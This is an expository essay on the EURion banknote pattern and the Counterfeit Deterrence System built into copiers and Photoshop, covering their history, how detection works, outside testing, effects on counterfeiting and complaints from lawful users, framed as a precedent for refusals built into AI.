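# The EURion constellation and counterfeit-deterrence software as a precedent for refusals built into AI

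## What are the EURion pattern and the Counterfeit Deterrence System, and who put them into ordinary tools?

Colour photocopiers refuse to copy many of the world's banknotes, and since 2003 Adobe Photoshop and several other imaging products have refused to process pictures of them. According to Mitchell's December 2022 trade-press article, *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, the image editor stops processing the picture and displays a dialog box saying that the application does not support the unauthorised processing of banknote designs. It then directs the user to rulesforuse.org, where central banks set out each country's rules on reproducing its notes.

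Both are built-in refusals, meaning that a tool's maker has set it to refuse a task it could otherwise perform for its user. A copier could copy a twenty-pound note, for example, but its manufacturer decided that it should not. Any such refusal depends on a detector, which can make two kinds of error. A false positive blocks a harmless input, such as a theatre ticket mistaken for money, and a false negative lets through an input that should be blocked. AI companies now build refusals into their systems too, but the banknote case has a record of about thirty years, which those systems mostly lack.

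### Two mechanisms, often taken for one

The EURion pattern and the Counterfeit Deterrence System are two separate mechanisms. They have different inventors, use different signals and are mostly found in different machines. Press accounts tend to describe them as a single technology. For example, *Don't bother trying to scan and print your banknotes*, a 2004 news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes software that looks for a pattern on the note and makes a printer, copier or program refuse when it finds one.

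The EURion constellation, the older of the two, is a pattern of five small circles, usually yellow, green or orange, repeated across a banknote at varying angles. Markus Kuhn, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, spotted it on the ten-euro note in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that would not reproduce banknotes. He named it after the constellation Orion and the currency code EUR. Designers often disguise the circles, for example as the heads of musical notes on one former Bank of England £20 note and as the zeros in rows of small yellow numbers on some US notes. Central banks have never agreed on a public name for the pattern, though the Reserve Bank of India came close to giving it one in 2005 when it announced a note with an "Omron anti-photocopying feature".

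The other mechanism is the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), detection technology that central banks supply to makers of imaging software, printers and scanners so that these products refuse banknote images. It detects a digital watermark, a signal hidden in an image that software can read but people normally do not notice. Digimarc, a company in Oregon, developed the technology. In 2004, Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, found that the detector in image editors does not rely on the EURion circles.

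The EURion pattern and the CDS are not always easy to separate. In January 2004 an Adobe spokesman told the government technology magazine GCN that many digital colour copiers also used the CDS technology. But officials kept the two apart in their own papers. *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential set of press answers drafted for US officials, covers the CDS at length. A separate section, headed "SC Marks", covers what stops a colour copier from copying Federal Reserve notes and whether the yellow numbers on the back are a security feature. The prepared answer to both questions is that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury do not comment on confidential features. Since the zeros in those yellow numbers form the circles of the EURion constellation, "SC marks" is very probably the officials' own term for it.

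That draft needs care as evidence because its date conflicts with its text. It is dated 11/03/08, apparently November 2008, but it describes what the central banks expect "by the end of 2003", so someone must have written that passage in 2003 or earlier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had asked federal agencies for records on printer tracking, and it says the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing released documents to it in December 2008. The date on the draft may therefore only show when an official printed the file.

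### From copiers to personal computers

The cooperation behind both mechanisms began in the early 1990s, when colour copying was spreading from large professional firms to small offices. European central banks formed a group to study the counterfeiting risk. Japan and North America soon joined, and it became Special Study Group 2, or SSG-2. It answered to the central bank governors of the G10, a group of eleven countries. The copier industry was almost entirely Japanese and negotiated through its trade association, the Japan Business Machine Makers Association.

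An early result of these talks was a tracing scheme, separate from either refusal. Colour copiers and printers put microscopic yellow dots on every page, which police could use to identify the machine. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history pieced together from released government documents, dates the scheme's start to about 1993. Its author thinks manufacturers volunteered because they feared regulation, or even a ban, if counterfeiters came to use their machines. That motive is plausible, but it is a guess. The documents give firmer evidence that by the mid-1990s central banks and copier makers had an established private channel for settling what a copier should do.

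The circles first appeared on German mark banknotes in about 1996, and then on Austrian, Belgian, Dutch and French notes in 1997. The best public evidence of their origin is US patent 5,845,008, which Omron, a Japanese electronics company, applied for in 1994. It covers a device that identifies an input image, and copiers, scanners and printers that contain the device. The patent suggests that Omron designed both the pattern and the method of detecting it, but neither the company nor the central banks have published the technical details.

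The minutes of an SSG-2 meeting in Stockholm on 12 June 1998 mention "common marks" that the euro notes would use (BIS 1998). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves central banks and acted as the group's secretariat, sent the minutes to members. SSG-2 owned the marks, and any company with an image-recognition product could develop its own detector for them. The marks are probably the EURion circles, though the minutes don't describe them. The minutes also record that Omron offered a checking system for banknote press rooms at ¥5 million a unit, provided it could sell twenty.

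By then the members were more worried about scanners and home computers, and Digimarc had come to present its watermark, which it had used to mark the ownership of material such as videos. It explained that a mark on a banknote could trigger a block when someone scanned the note, opened the file or printed it. The same product might also be able to detect the common marks. The delegates asked whether the watermark would survive intaglio printing (the raised printing used on banknotes), whether it would slow scanners down and how often it would produce false positives. The product was still in its first trial phase, but those at the meeting thought false positives very unlikely because the mark carried digital information.

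The delegates liked what they saw, with "virtually no reservations", though they had doubts about hacking, how quickly the software would spread and open-ended royalties. There was also a problem of principle, because the specification for the euro note ruled out any feature that only one supplier could provide. The common marks met that requirement, but Digimarc's system relied partly on the company's own intellectual property, which made it harder to define what the central banks would own. The members decided to raise the matter with Digimarc before a final agreement, and provisionally budgeted $1.5 million for the company in the first half of 1999.

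Digimarc's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1999), filed that November shortly before the company went public, disclosed a multi-year contract with "a global consortium of leading central banks". The consortium supplied 51% of Digimarc's revenue in 1998 and 92% in the first nine months of 1999, or about $3.9 million out of $4.2 million. Digimarc had to warn investors about this dependence, but the contract required it to keep secret the banks' identities, the system's design and the timetable for deployment.

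Digimarc, a private company, built the detector, but the central banks controlled who could have it. Digimarc's contract with BIS, the *Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement*, is public in heavily redacted form. It gave BIS the exclusive right to grant licences for the CDS and to direct Digimarc to grant them. When the person BIS had put in charge made a written request, Digimarc had ten business days to begin making the licence offer. It also had to help with integration and run verification tests.

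In May 2000 the G10 governors authorised a group of central banks to develop a system against PC-based counterfeiting. That date comes from the official account, BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*, but the trial phase with Digimarc was already under way two years earlier. Around 2000, the group changed how it presented itself in public. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money*, a trade report on the G10 working party, described the group as seeking support from banks and talking to hardware and software companies to get them to accept the technology. The group took the name Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) and still promotes the CDS under that name.

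Photoshop CS shipped with the CDS in October 2003. Many accounts, including Mitchell's, date the system to 2004, perhaps because users only noticed it and protested in January of that year. The CDS was in use even before Photoshop CS. Adobe's spokesman told GCN that other software companies had used it first, and according to the draft press answers, "millions of PC devices" already contained it, with tens of millions expected by the end of 2003.

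The central banks had prepared for the system to be discovered. On 6 January 2004 Foster, a Federal Reserve official, circulated draft wording for a public statement (Foster 2004). Three days later the CBCDG faxed its members to warn them that American journalists were asking about the system (CBCDG 2004). In the fax, which ran to 21 pages with the communication plan attached, the group told spokespersons to keep to the prepared answers and asked members to fax the chairman anything urgent that appeared in print. The formal announcement came on 9 March 2004, about five months after Photoshop CS went on sale.

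### What the manufacturers agreed to

A Federal Reserve spokeswoman told GCN that the group gave the CDS to the imaging industry free of charge, and that the Federal Reserve had approached the industry for help. Adobe and Jasc, the maker of Paint Shop Pro, received a finished module to plug into their programs, but not the source code or, reportedly, the details of the algorithm. The BIS contract required Digimarc to deposit the source code with an escrow agent, a neutral custodian. A software maker could therefore choose whether to include the refusal, but could not inspect how the module identified pictures of money.

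In return, the companies kept quiet. Foster wrote in a draft that printer vendors "have agreed not to release details" of the technology or their plans for it. The group had also asked Adobe not to publicise the code, and Adobe promised web pages explaining the feature only after the press had found it. The companies using the CDS also agreed on a statement about themselves, which officials were to give out without commenting further on any firm. It mentioned "all major inkjet printer manufacturers in the world" but named none. One rehearsed question was whether Microsoft, Intel, Adobe, Compaq or HP supported the system, and the rehearsed answer was that the central banks did not disclose identities.

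Some of this secrecy was habit. In an article on CashEssentials, a website about cash, a former Bank of Finland official recalls that central banks long treated silence about a note's features as part of its security. The Finnish bank's 1981 brochure on the subject was so confidential that the official had trouble getting a copy even as an employee. Central banks now advertise the features that shoppers and cashiers can check by hand, but they still keep quiet about those meant for machines.

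In March 2004, users were assured that the technology could not track what they did and that they would notice no difference in performance. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* later added that independent third-party testing had confirmed the privacy claim, but did not name the tester. Outsiders could not easily check that claim, and it came from a group whose predecessor had helped run the tracing scheme without telling the public. Central banks promised to provide approved images for people with a lawful reason to reproduce a note. In the United States, people could download these from a government website.

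All these documents, from Foster's email to the current website, use the word "voluntary". It is accurate in that no law obliged Adobe or the printer makers to take part, but it is less clear that the offer came without pressure. The same *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that a number of countries are considering legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions.

### The mandate that Europe considered

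The European Central Bank (ECB) wanted to go further, with a law requiring manufacturers and importers of PC hardware and software to build in the CBCDG's modules. *Euro banknotes* (2004), an article in the ECB's August bulletin, reported that the bank had announced a public consultation on EU-wide legislation. Pinsent Masons, relying on The Observer newspaper, reported that the EU was already drafting such a law and would publish it before the end of the year.

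A year later, the ECB published another long review, *The euro banknotes* (2005), whose sections on counterfeiting and research do not mention a mandate. The *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025), written for a new EU anti-counterfeiting programme, lists the CDS among the existing defences but does not propose a law to require it. The proposal seems to have lapsed, though it is unclear why. The industry may have objected, or the ECB may have decided that enough manufacturers had joined voluntarily.

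### The system today

According to its website, checked in July 2026, the CBCDG has 36 members: the ECB and the central banks or note printers of 35 countries. Other figures in circulation are older. The group had 27 members at the announcement in March 2004, and its question-and-answer page still gives 32. An earlier CBCDG list gave 35, after Latvia, Lithuania and South Africa were added, and Croatia has joined since. China, India and Egypt print five-circle marks on their notes but do not belong to the group.

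The first publicly named chairman was Marc Salade of the National Bank of Belgium, in 2004. By December 2022, Erick Lacourrège of the Banque de France chaired the executive committee. The membership page does not list a current chair.

Digimarc is still the supplier. Its *Annual Report 2012* records a twelve-year extension to the central bank contract, and Digimarc (2022) announced a further five-year extension, agreed two years early, to 31 December 2029. By then Digimarc, which the Stockholm delegates hesitated to depend on in 1998, will have held the work for more than thirty years.

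It is harder to establish which products contain the CDS. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro are confirmed, and the agreed statement covers the big inkjet manufacturers as a class. The ECB confirmed in November 2025 that the group still supports and uses such systems. But the central banks still have a policy of not identifying the companies, so a buyer may have to test a particular scanner with a banknote to find out whether it will refuse to copy one.

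## How do machines recognise a banknote, and how reliably?

Most of what the public knows about the two detectors comes from outsiders who tested copiers and computers with banknotes, or altered pictures of banknotes, and noted which ones the machines refused. Patents provide some further information about the detector for the circles, but much less is publicly known about the CDS.

### How a copier finds the circles

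Kuhn published his discovery in a single page, *The EURion Constellation*, dated 8 February 2002, about five weeks after euro cash entered circulation. He described the circles as about 1 mm wide and easiest to see in the blue channel of a scan. He wrote that a machine could find them with a matched filter and then test whether they form the right arrangement. Kuhn was inferring the method from outside, but Omron's patents describe a similar procedure.

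The patents also explain why banknotes carry a special mark instead of relying on copiers programmed to recognise each note's design. *Image processing device and method for identifying an input image* (Katoh, Ohmae and colleagues, 1998) describes an earlier device that looked for the features of a particular banknote. It scanned the page once to find the watermark, again to find the edges and corners, and a third time to check for a red seal in the right place. This was slow and used a lot of memory, so the device could only handle a few kinds of note. It also could not recognise a note that a central bank issued after the copier left the factory. If every new note carries the same mark, the copier only has to detect that mark.

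A copier that detects banknotes by the EURion constellation can mistake other sheets bearing the pattern for money. Some cheques and title certificates carry it too, because their issuers want copiers to refuse them. Clayton (2004) reported in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to make one copier signal that it had found currency.

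Detection starts with colour. A scanner records each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow ink absorbs blue light and reflects the other two, so a yellow circle on white paper looks dark in the blue channel and almost disappears in the red and green. People also find yellow on white hard to see. In *Image processing method and device and scanner and printer equipped with same*, another Omron patent, Sonoda, Akagi and colleagues (2000) count this as an advantage because marks that are hard to find are harder to tamper with. Their device keeps only pixels that are dark in blue and whose red and green values fall within the range expected for the ink.

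The next step is to find the shapes. A matched filter is a small template of the thing being sought, in this case a circle of the right size. The computer slides the template across the image, and at each position it multiplies every template value by the pixel underneath and adds up the results:

score(x, y) = Σ T(u, v) × I(x + u, y + v)

Here, I is the image, T is the template, and the sum runs over all the template's pixels. If the template's values add up to zero, a plain patch of paper scores zero however bright it is, while a circle of the right size produces a sharp peak. The computer treats each peak above a threshold as a possible circle.

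It then has to check whether any five of these candidates form the right arrangement. On euro, pound and dollar notes, one circle sits among four others. Notes from China, India and several other countries have a different version, with the five circles at the corners of a pentagon.

Five points have ten distances between them. Rotating the note changes none of these distances, and enlarging it multiplies them all by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. A program can therefore divide all ten distances by the longest and compare the results with a stored list, without knowing the angle or size of the note. The match has to be close, because a page with 100 yellow specks contains about 75 million groups of five, and with a loose tolerance at least one would probably match by accident.

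Real machines seem to use the size as well. In tests reported in *Recognizing Banknote Patterns for Protecting Economic Transactions*, Nieves, Ruiz-Agundez and García Bringas found that one complete constellation was enough, in any orientation, but that its measurements always had to be the same. This makes sense for a copier, which scans at a known resolution and so can work out the true size of anything on the glass. Checking the size also rules out many accidental patterns.

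The Omron device handles orientation more crudely. In Sonoda and colleagues' example, the marks are tiny triangles placed along the outlines of two squares, and the device tries only four orientations because people usually lay a document straight on the glass. The designers could scatter dummy marks around the real ones to confuse anyone trying to remove them. The device scores how well the marks fit the stored pattern. If the score is high enough, it signals the copier to stop or to print a black page.

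Nobody has published error rates for these detectors. Their reliability may also differ between machines, because SSG-2 let each company develop its own detector for the common marks. *Recognition of Secret Banknote Patterns* (2010), a set of slides from the Nieves project, notes that not all hardware and software supported the feature. *Anti-Counterfeiting for Polymer Banknotes Based on Polymer Substrate Fingerprinting* (Wang, Toreini and Hao, 2021) says that the built-in software of flatbed scanners looks for patterns such as the EURion constellation and stops the scan when it finds one. The paper mentions this in passing, to explain the choice of equipment, and doesn't report a test of it.

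Detecting the circles also requires a reasonably sharp image. At 300 dots per inch, a 1 mm circle is about 12 pixels wide (300 ÷ 25.4 = 11.8) and covers roughly 110 pixels. At 72 dots per inch, once a common setting for pictures on screens, it is about 3 pixels wide and covers about six, too few to distinguish it from a speck. A copier's manufacturer controls the resolution of every scan, but people open pictures of any resolution in Photoshop. That may be one reason the central banks wanted a different signal for software.

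### Murdoch's tests of the CDS

When image editors began refusing to open images of banknotes, people at first assumed that the software was detecting the EURion circles. Murdoch tested this by automatically generating many altered banknote images and checking which ones the software would open. He published the results on a web page, *Software Detection of Currency* (2004).

The detector did not block his image of a piece of a £10 note that contained every set of circles he knew of. When he extended the piece by a single column of pixels, the detector blocked it, and still did so after he blanked out the circles. The circles were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for detection. Paint Shop Pro and Photoshop CS also refused to open a fragment of the new US $20 note that contained no constellation.

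Another theory was that the software used a colour histogram, a count of how many pixels of each shade an image has. Murdoch ruled that out by finding two images with identical histograms, only one of which the software blocked.

Paint Shop Pro and Photoshop CS opened and refused the same borderline images, as one would expect if both contained the same module. Murdoch found the letters "DMRC", Digimarc's stock ticker symbol, in the module's code. Murdoch and Laurie's talk *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Berlin, December 2004) listed HP printer drivers and Canon scanner software among the other products that contained the detector.

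Murdoch then looked for the smallest piece of a note that the detector would recognise. He took a scan of an English £20 note, 3524 by 1906 pixels, and cut squares of different sizes from starting points 500 pixels apart. The smallest square that the software still recognised was 319 by 319 pixels, about 1.5% of the scan's area. The note was 149 mm long, so this square was about 13.5 mm across on paper. The smallest recognised square from another corner of the note was 320 pixels across. Because his starting points were so far apart, he may well have missed smaller pieces that would have triggered the detector.

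This result suggests that the signal is repeated across much of the note, so cropping a picture does not necessarily remove it. But Murdoch and Laurie reported that the detector responded most to areas of very fine lines. Banknote designers vary the angle of such lines by amounts too small for the eye to notice, so a copy made at a lower resolution shows a visible rippling effect.

### The evidence for a watermark

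Murdoch and Laurie also watched the code run. It split an image into segments, sharpened them and applied a frequency transform, which represents a picture as a set of repeating patterns, from coarse to fine. Another step converted between ordinary coordinates and log-polar ones, which describe each point by its angle and the logarithm of its distance from a centre.

Watermarking researchers use both steps to help software detect watermarks in pictures that someone has moved, turned or resized. Moving a picture sideways leaves the strength of each repeating pattern unchanged. In log-polar coordinates, rotating the picture adds the same amount to every angle, and resizing it adds the same amount to the logarithm of every distance, so software can search for either change as a simple shift. The ratios between distances serve roughly the same purpose in recognising the five circles.

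Digimarc's contract with BIS also supports the watermark explanation. It describes the CDS as an improvement on the company's existing copyright-protection system. Redactions cover most of the definition of "digital watermark", but the remaining text gives examples such as "generally imperceptible changes" and slight local changes to a printed document. Small adjustments to fine lines would fit that description and explain why the detector responded most strongly to those areas. This is still an inference, because the central banks have never said which part of any note carries the watermark.

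### Few false positives, more missed banknotes

Murdoch got another clue from how long the software took. Ordinary pictures opened quickly, and unaltered banknotes soon produced the error message. Borderline images took a few seconds longer, whether the software accepted or rejected them.

From this Murdoch inferred that the detector applies a series of tests, quickest first, and keeps a running score of how much the image resembles a banknote. The program refuses the image if the score reaches an upper limit and opens it if the score falls to a lower one. An image that scores in between goes on to the next test, which is slower and presumably more accurate. With made-up limits of +10 and −10, a holiday photo might score −12 on the first test and open at once, while a complete banknote might score +13 and be refused just as fast. A doctored fragment that scored +4 would need further tests.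 The timings fit this explanation well, but he did not confirm it from the code.

In a system like this, the limits determine which mistakes are more common. With a higher upper limit, fewer innocent pictures reach it, but more banknotes fail to reach it too. The designer must also decide what the software does with an image that is still between the limits after the last test. If the software opens such images, some banknotes will get through. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given set of tests, reducing one tends to increase the other.

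Murdoch concluded that the CDS was designed to err towards missing banknotes rather than blocking innocent images. He had not managed to produce a false positive. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a false-positive rate, because he did not say how many innocent images he had tried. Even 1,000 in a row without a mistake would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000.

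Better evidence of the priority comes from Adobe. According to Murdoch, the company said it had rejected versions that the central banks proposed before the one in Photoshop CS, because their false positive rate was unacceptable. The early versions evidently fell short of what the delegates in Stockholm had expected in 1998, and Adobe, which had customers to lose, insisted on an improvement.

Adobe had good reason to be strict about false positives, because hardly any of the pictures people open in Photoshop are banknotes. To use invented figures, suppose that one image in 100,000 is a banknote and that the detector wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of the other images. A million images would then include ten banknotes and about 100 wrongly blocked images. Even if the detector caught all ten banknotes, about ten in every eleven refusals would be mistakes. Any detector that looks for something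 rare has this problem unless its false positive rate is very low.

The trade-off was that altered images of banknotes often escaped detection in Murdoch's tests. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006), a poster about the work, again reported that some minor changes were enough to avoid detection. The detector was therefore dependable on unaltered scans of notes but much less so on altered ones. Because these tests used deliberately altered images, they don't show what share of banknote pictures the software missed in everyday use.

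Murdoch's results also describe software from 2003 and 2004, and Digimarc has had more than twenty years to improve the detector. Later public technical work deals mainly with the circles. The CDS algorithm, the exact form of the watermark and both error rates remain secret. Even the circles may hold more information than outsiders have worked out. Clayton mentioned a suggestion that the way the groups of five are combined identifies the issuing bank, but he knew of no firm results.

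## Did the refusals reduce counterfeiting, and what did they cost lawful users?

Central banks wanted the CDS to raise the "cost, time, and visibility" of counterfeiting on a personal computer. They were mainly targeting amateurs with scanners and inkjet printers. In draft wording from January 2004, Foster added that the programme would work only once manufacturers had deployed it widely. Counterfeiting is now low in the United States, Canada and the euro area, but no published study isolates the effect of the refusals, and much of the decline seems to have other causes.

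### Counterfeiting since the refusals

In the United States, the share of counterfeits made on digital equipment kept growing, from under 1% in 1995 to 54% in 2005, according to the National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006). Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) repeated a Secret Service figure of nearly 60% for the previous fiscal year, when the authorities recovered $88.7 million in fakes. The later figure seems to measure value rather than the number of notes, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a fall. Nextgov also described a woman who scrubbed the ink off $5 bills with degreaser and a toothbrush and reprinted them as $50s and $100s on a Hewlett-Packard printer. Some HP drivers contained the detector by then, though it is unclear whether hers did.

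A growing share doesn't prove that the refusals failed. Good printers became cheap in the same years, and without the refusals the share might have grown faster.

The total amount of counterfeiting is a better guide, and Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, gives the fullest figures. The Secret Service recorded $43.4 million in fakes passed to the American public in 2004 and $102 million in 2023. Genuine currency grew much faster, so fakes became a smaller share of the money in circulation. Judson estimates that at most one note in 40,000 in domestic circulation was fake in 2023, and probably one in 80,000. The official estimate for 2005 was one in 10,000. Part of that drop comes from better information about how quickly fakes are caught. Judson credits the rest to more secure notes and public education, without mentioning the refusals, and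 says it is impossible to know how much each factor contributed.

The $100 note offers a rough comparison because it did not carry the EURion circles until a new design reached the public in October 2013. It probably lacked the CDS watermark in the early years too. *Anti-Counterfeiting Software* (Homren, 2004) quotes a columnist whose copy of Photoshop CS did not recognise a $100 note, although another column in the same magazine listed the $100 among the blocked notes. Yet Federal Reserve cash offices found 56.7 suspected fakes per million $100 notes in 1996 and 12.3 in 2012, a fall of 78%, so something other than the circles must have caused most of the decline.

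Shops and commercial banks catch most bad fakes before they reach the Federal Reserve, so the Fed counts in that comparison mainly reflect good forgeries, which the refusals were never likely to stop. Judson's breakdown by quality is more useful for judging casual copying. It shows that amateurs were still copying notes twenty years after Photoshop began refusing banknote images. Nearly 90% of the fake notes of $20 and below were low-quality, the kind people typically make on inkjet printers or copiers.

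Canada had a much worse counterfeiting problem and a much larger fall. People passed 552,700 counterfeit notes there in 2004 and 62,418 in 2014. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* attributed the early part of the decline mainly to the more secure Canadian Journey notes and to police breaking up counterfeiting operations. It also mentioned tougher courts and more careful retailers. But the Canadian Journey notes carried the circles as well as features for cashiers to check. When a central bank credits a new design, some of the effect may therefore come from the refusals, and the figures don't show how much.

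According to *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*, compiled by Canada's national police, the RCMP, inkjet and toner printing accounted for 99.7% of the fakes that people passed or police seized in 2014, or about 76,000 notes. The number fell to about 20,000 in 2015. Canada had recently moved from paper to polymer notes, which are harder to imitate on a home printer. Both series carried the circles, so they cannot explain the drop.

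The digital share had fallen to 20% by 2024, but it rose to 36% in 2025, and the number of digital fakes went from about 14,000 to 71,000. Large seizures can distort these totals. Police seized 154,622 counterfeit notes in 2025, while people passed 42,204. Even so, the Bank of Canada's *Affidavit Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) describes many counterfeits as the work of inkjet printers and colour copiers.

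Every euro note has carried the circles since 2002, yet the counterfeiting rate has both risen and fallen. It averaged nearly 50 counterfeits per million genuine notes in the middle of the last decade, according to Mitchell in *Euro Counterfeits on the Rise Again*. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives 14 per million for 2025, one of the lowest rates since the currency began. Most of the fakes had no security features or only very poor imitations.

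These rates also make counterfeiting look rarer than it is for people who use cash. Reid points out in *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* that only about 20% of banknotes are used for payments, while the rates count all of them. If every fake is among the notes that people spend, 14 per million becomes about 70 per million (14 ÷ 0.2). A rate can also fall because people are hoarding more genuine notes.

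To isolate the refusals' effect, a researcher would need to know which machines had a detector and when, then compare counterfeiting across places or denominations with different coverage. Central banks could attempt this, but outsiders can't, because the banks keep the list of products secret. Even with that list, it would be hard to count the people who gave up when Photoshop showed them an error message.

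### "Cat's out of the bag"

Adobe's trouble began when a Photoshop user tried to open a picture of a $20 note that a customer had sent. Network World's *No can scan* (2004) says the picture showed the note fluttering like a flag, in colours far from the real ones. The user asked about it on Adobe's forum, and others soon found that their copies of the program did the same.

On the evening of 7 January 2004, Kevin Connor, Adobe's director of product management, emailed Richard Wall at the Bank of Canada under the subject line "Cat's out of the bag...". Connor wrote that the outcry had finally started, a little later than expected. The central banks had given Adobe prepared answers for journalists and telephone callers, but nothing suitable for an online forum. So Connor drafted a reply and asked Wall whether it was acceptable before Adobe posted it.

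The next morning, Foster forwarded the exchange to American officials in the email *Cat's out of the bag* (2004). Foster thought the draft was fine with a few minor edits and consistent with the CBCDG's communications policy. Foster added, "The situation is unfolding much as we anticipated."

Connor posted the reply that evening. Nagash (2004), in *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?*, copied it to a photographers' forum, so readers can compare it with the draft. The final version was longer and more careful. It pointed out that most colour copiers already refused to copy money and promised that Adobe was not on the road to becoming "Big Brother". It left out the name of the CBCDG and a remark that Adobe had tried to "largely satisfy government requests" without affecting normal use. The emails don't show who made these changes. The posted reply said that Adobe had included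 the CDS at the central banks' request, but it didn't mention that the banks had been shown the reply.

Both versions made the same argument for the feature. Connor wrote that whoever is holding counterfeit money last takes the loss, and no government pays them back. The Bank of Canada's affidavit confirms that no central bank reimburses people for fakes. By its calculation, a food shop with a 5% profit margin must sell about $2,000 worth of goods to make up for one fake $100 note. The loss to society as a whole is smaller than that example might suggest. Judson calculates that the $102 million in counterfeits passed in the United States in 2023 came to about 30 cents per resident.

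The Associated Press started asking questions on 9 January. The Bank of Canada's *Media Enquiry regarding CDS* (2004) records that a bank official discussed the shift to inkjet counterfeiting but declined to say how the technology worked, which companies used it or which central banks took part. The resulting story, carried by CRN as *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, cited experts who described the technology as a rare case of the American technology industry adding outside code to its products at officials' request.

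### Lawful users without a lawful route

The most concrete complaint came from people who were allowed to use images of banknotes. Jason Sheldon, a British graphic designer, had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes, but Photoshop CS would not open the images. Adobe's support staff advised him to get special images from the Bank, which had never heard of them, according to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004).

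Many people do not need permission to copy a banknote. American rules allowed anyone to print a one-sided colour picture of a note if it was less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size and they deleted the files afterwards. Oppermann, writing on a security mailing list, pointed out that euro reproductions are also legal within set limits. The columnist whom Homren quotes noticed that the US Secret Service could not have used Photoshop CS to make its web page about these rules if its example had been the new $20 note.

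A more accurate detector would not solve this problem. In Sheldon's case the software correctly detected a banknote in the picture, but the refusal was still wrong. The software refuses when the user opens the file, but whether a reproduction is legal depends on what they do later, such as what size they print it and whether they print both sides.

Adobe referred these users to the central banks' approved images. This was a reasonable solution for many designers in the United States. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing supplied pictures of the new $20 note, and later in 2004 it offered downloads of the new $50, according to a news story copied by Elan0204, in *us offers internet downloads of new 50 bill*. But Connor's reply left each central bank to provide the images, and Adobe switched on the refusal without making sure that they existed. Standard images also didn't help collectors who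 wanted to scan their own notes. Connor called the affected customers a "small group", which is plausible, but nobody published a count.

### Secret code, blocking and tracing

Other users minded the secrecy more than the refusal. One contributor to Nagash's thread, who had been responsible for buying millions of dollars' worth of Adobe products over 14 years, wrote that Adobe had broken their trust by documenting every trivial new feature except this one. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, told the press that Adobe should have notified customers prominently, and wondered how closely the company had been allowed to examine the code. Connor said in CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers* that the bankers had asked Adobe not to mention the feature in the instructions, and that the average customer would never encounter it.

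The central banks said that disclosure would help counterfeiters defeat the system. That is a good reason to hide how the detector works but a poor reason to hide that it exists, since a counterfeiter would learn that from the first error message. A line in the manual could have helped honest buyers decide whether to pay $649 for the program.

The anti-copying measures in printers were also secret. *HP printers and currency anti-copying measures* (Harkless, 2004) quotes a security researcher who found the central banks' web address in HP printer drivers dating back to at least summer 2002. The affected printers printed about an inch of a banknote and then stopped. The researcher asked whether future versions might "phone home" and report the user. Network World raised the same worry about Photoshop, because Adobe's licence allowed the program to contact websites.

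Blocking a copy intrudes less on privacy than tracing it. A refusal affects only someone trying to copy a banknote, and that person can see it happen. The yellow tracking dots record the printer's serial number and often the date and time. They appear on letters and political leaflets as well as fake money, and most people never notice them. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* describes how its researchers and volunteers decoded the dots on Xerox DocuColor printers by comparing test pages sent in by supporters.

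The dots have since turned up on documents unrelated to money. In 2017 researchers read them on a leaked US National Security Agency report and found that it was printed at 6:20 a.m. on 9 May. According to Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (2017), the government probably did not need the dots to find the suspect, because an internal audit showed that only six people had printed the report. But the dots could identify a more careful source, and privacy advocates have complained that no law limits the use of the dots to counterfeiting cases.

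The CDS is not supposed to do any of this. In messages for spokespeople, Foster (2004) wrote that it "does only one thing", which is to make counterfeiting harder. The assurance is believable because anyone can check whether a program sends data over the internet, and no public evidence has emerged that the detector does.

### Speed and evasion

Some users complained that Photoshop CS was slow to open files and blamed the detector. Adobe replied that most operations did not use it and that the delay was often "just a fraction of a second". Murdoch's timings largely support Adobe. Slowness seems the weakest of the users' complaints, although they had no version of Photoshop CS without the detector for a clean comparison.

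Their claim that the refusal was easy to get around was better supported. Murdoch found that small changes to an image could defeat the detector, and ordinary users had simpler options. About four hours after Nagash's thread began, someone posted a way to get a blocked picture into Photoshop through another Adobe program. People could also keep using Photoshop 7 or switch to GIMP, a free image editor whose source code anyone can change. Network World's columnist concluded that the system "can never work".

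Defenders replied that the software only had to stop casual copying. Bruce Schneier, a security expert often critical of such measures, told reporters that it did so and that he couldn't think of any ill effects. One forum user compared it to a door lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop every thief. The comparison fits the system as a whole better than Photoshop alone. By March 2004 about 90% of printer drivers reportedly contained the technology, and scanners were to follow, so switching to another image editor would not always be enough to avoid it.

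The refusal probably deterred people who tried to copy a note on impulse and gave up at the first error message. But a casual copier willing to search the internet for ten minutes could often find a workaround, and a professional with an offset press didn't need Photoshop. The benefit was limited, as the large number of poor-quality fakes still in circulation suggests.

### From money to other documents

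Many users feared that the restrictions would spread beyond banknotes. They asked whether Adobe would next block copyrighted or sexually explicit pictures, and one imagined a word processor that wouldn't let even a scriptwriter type a ransom note. Connor replied that Adobe had no interest in stopping people from doing things in Photoshop, and that central banks had no reason to restrict anything except banknotes.

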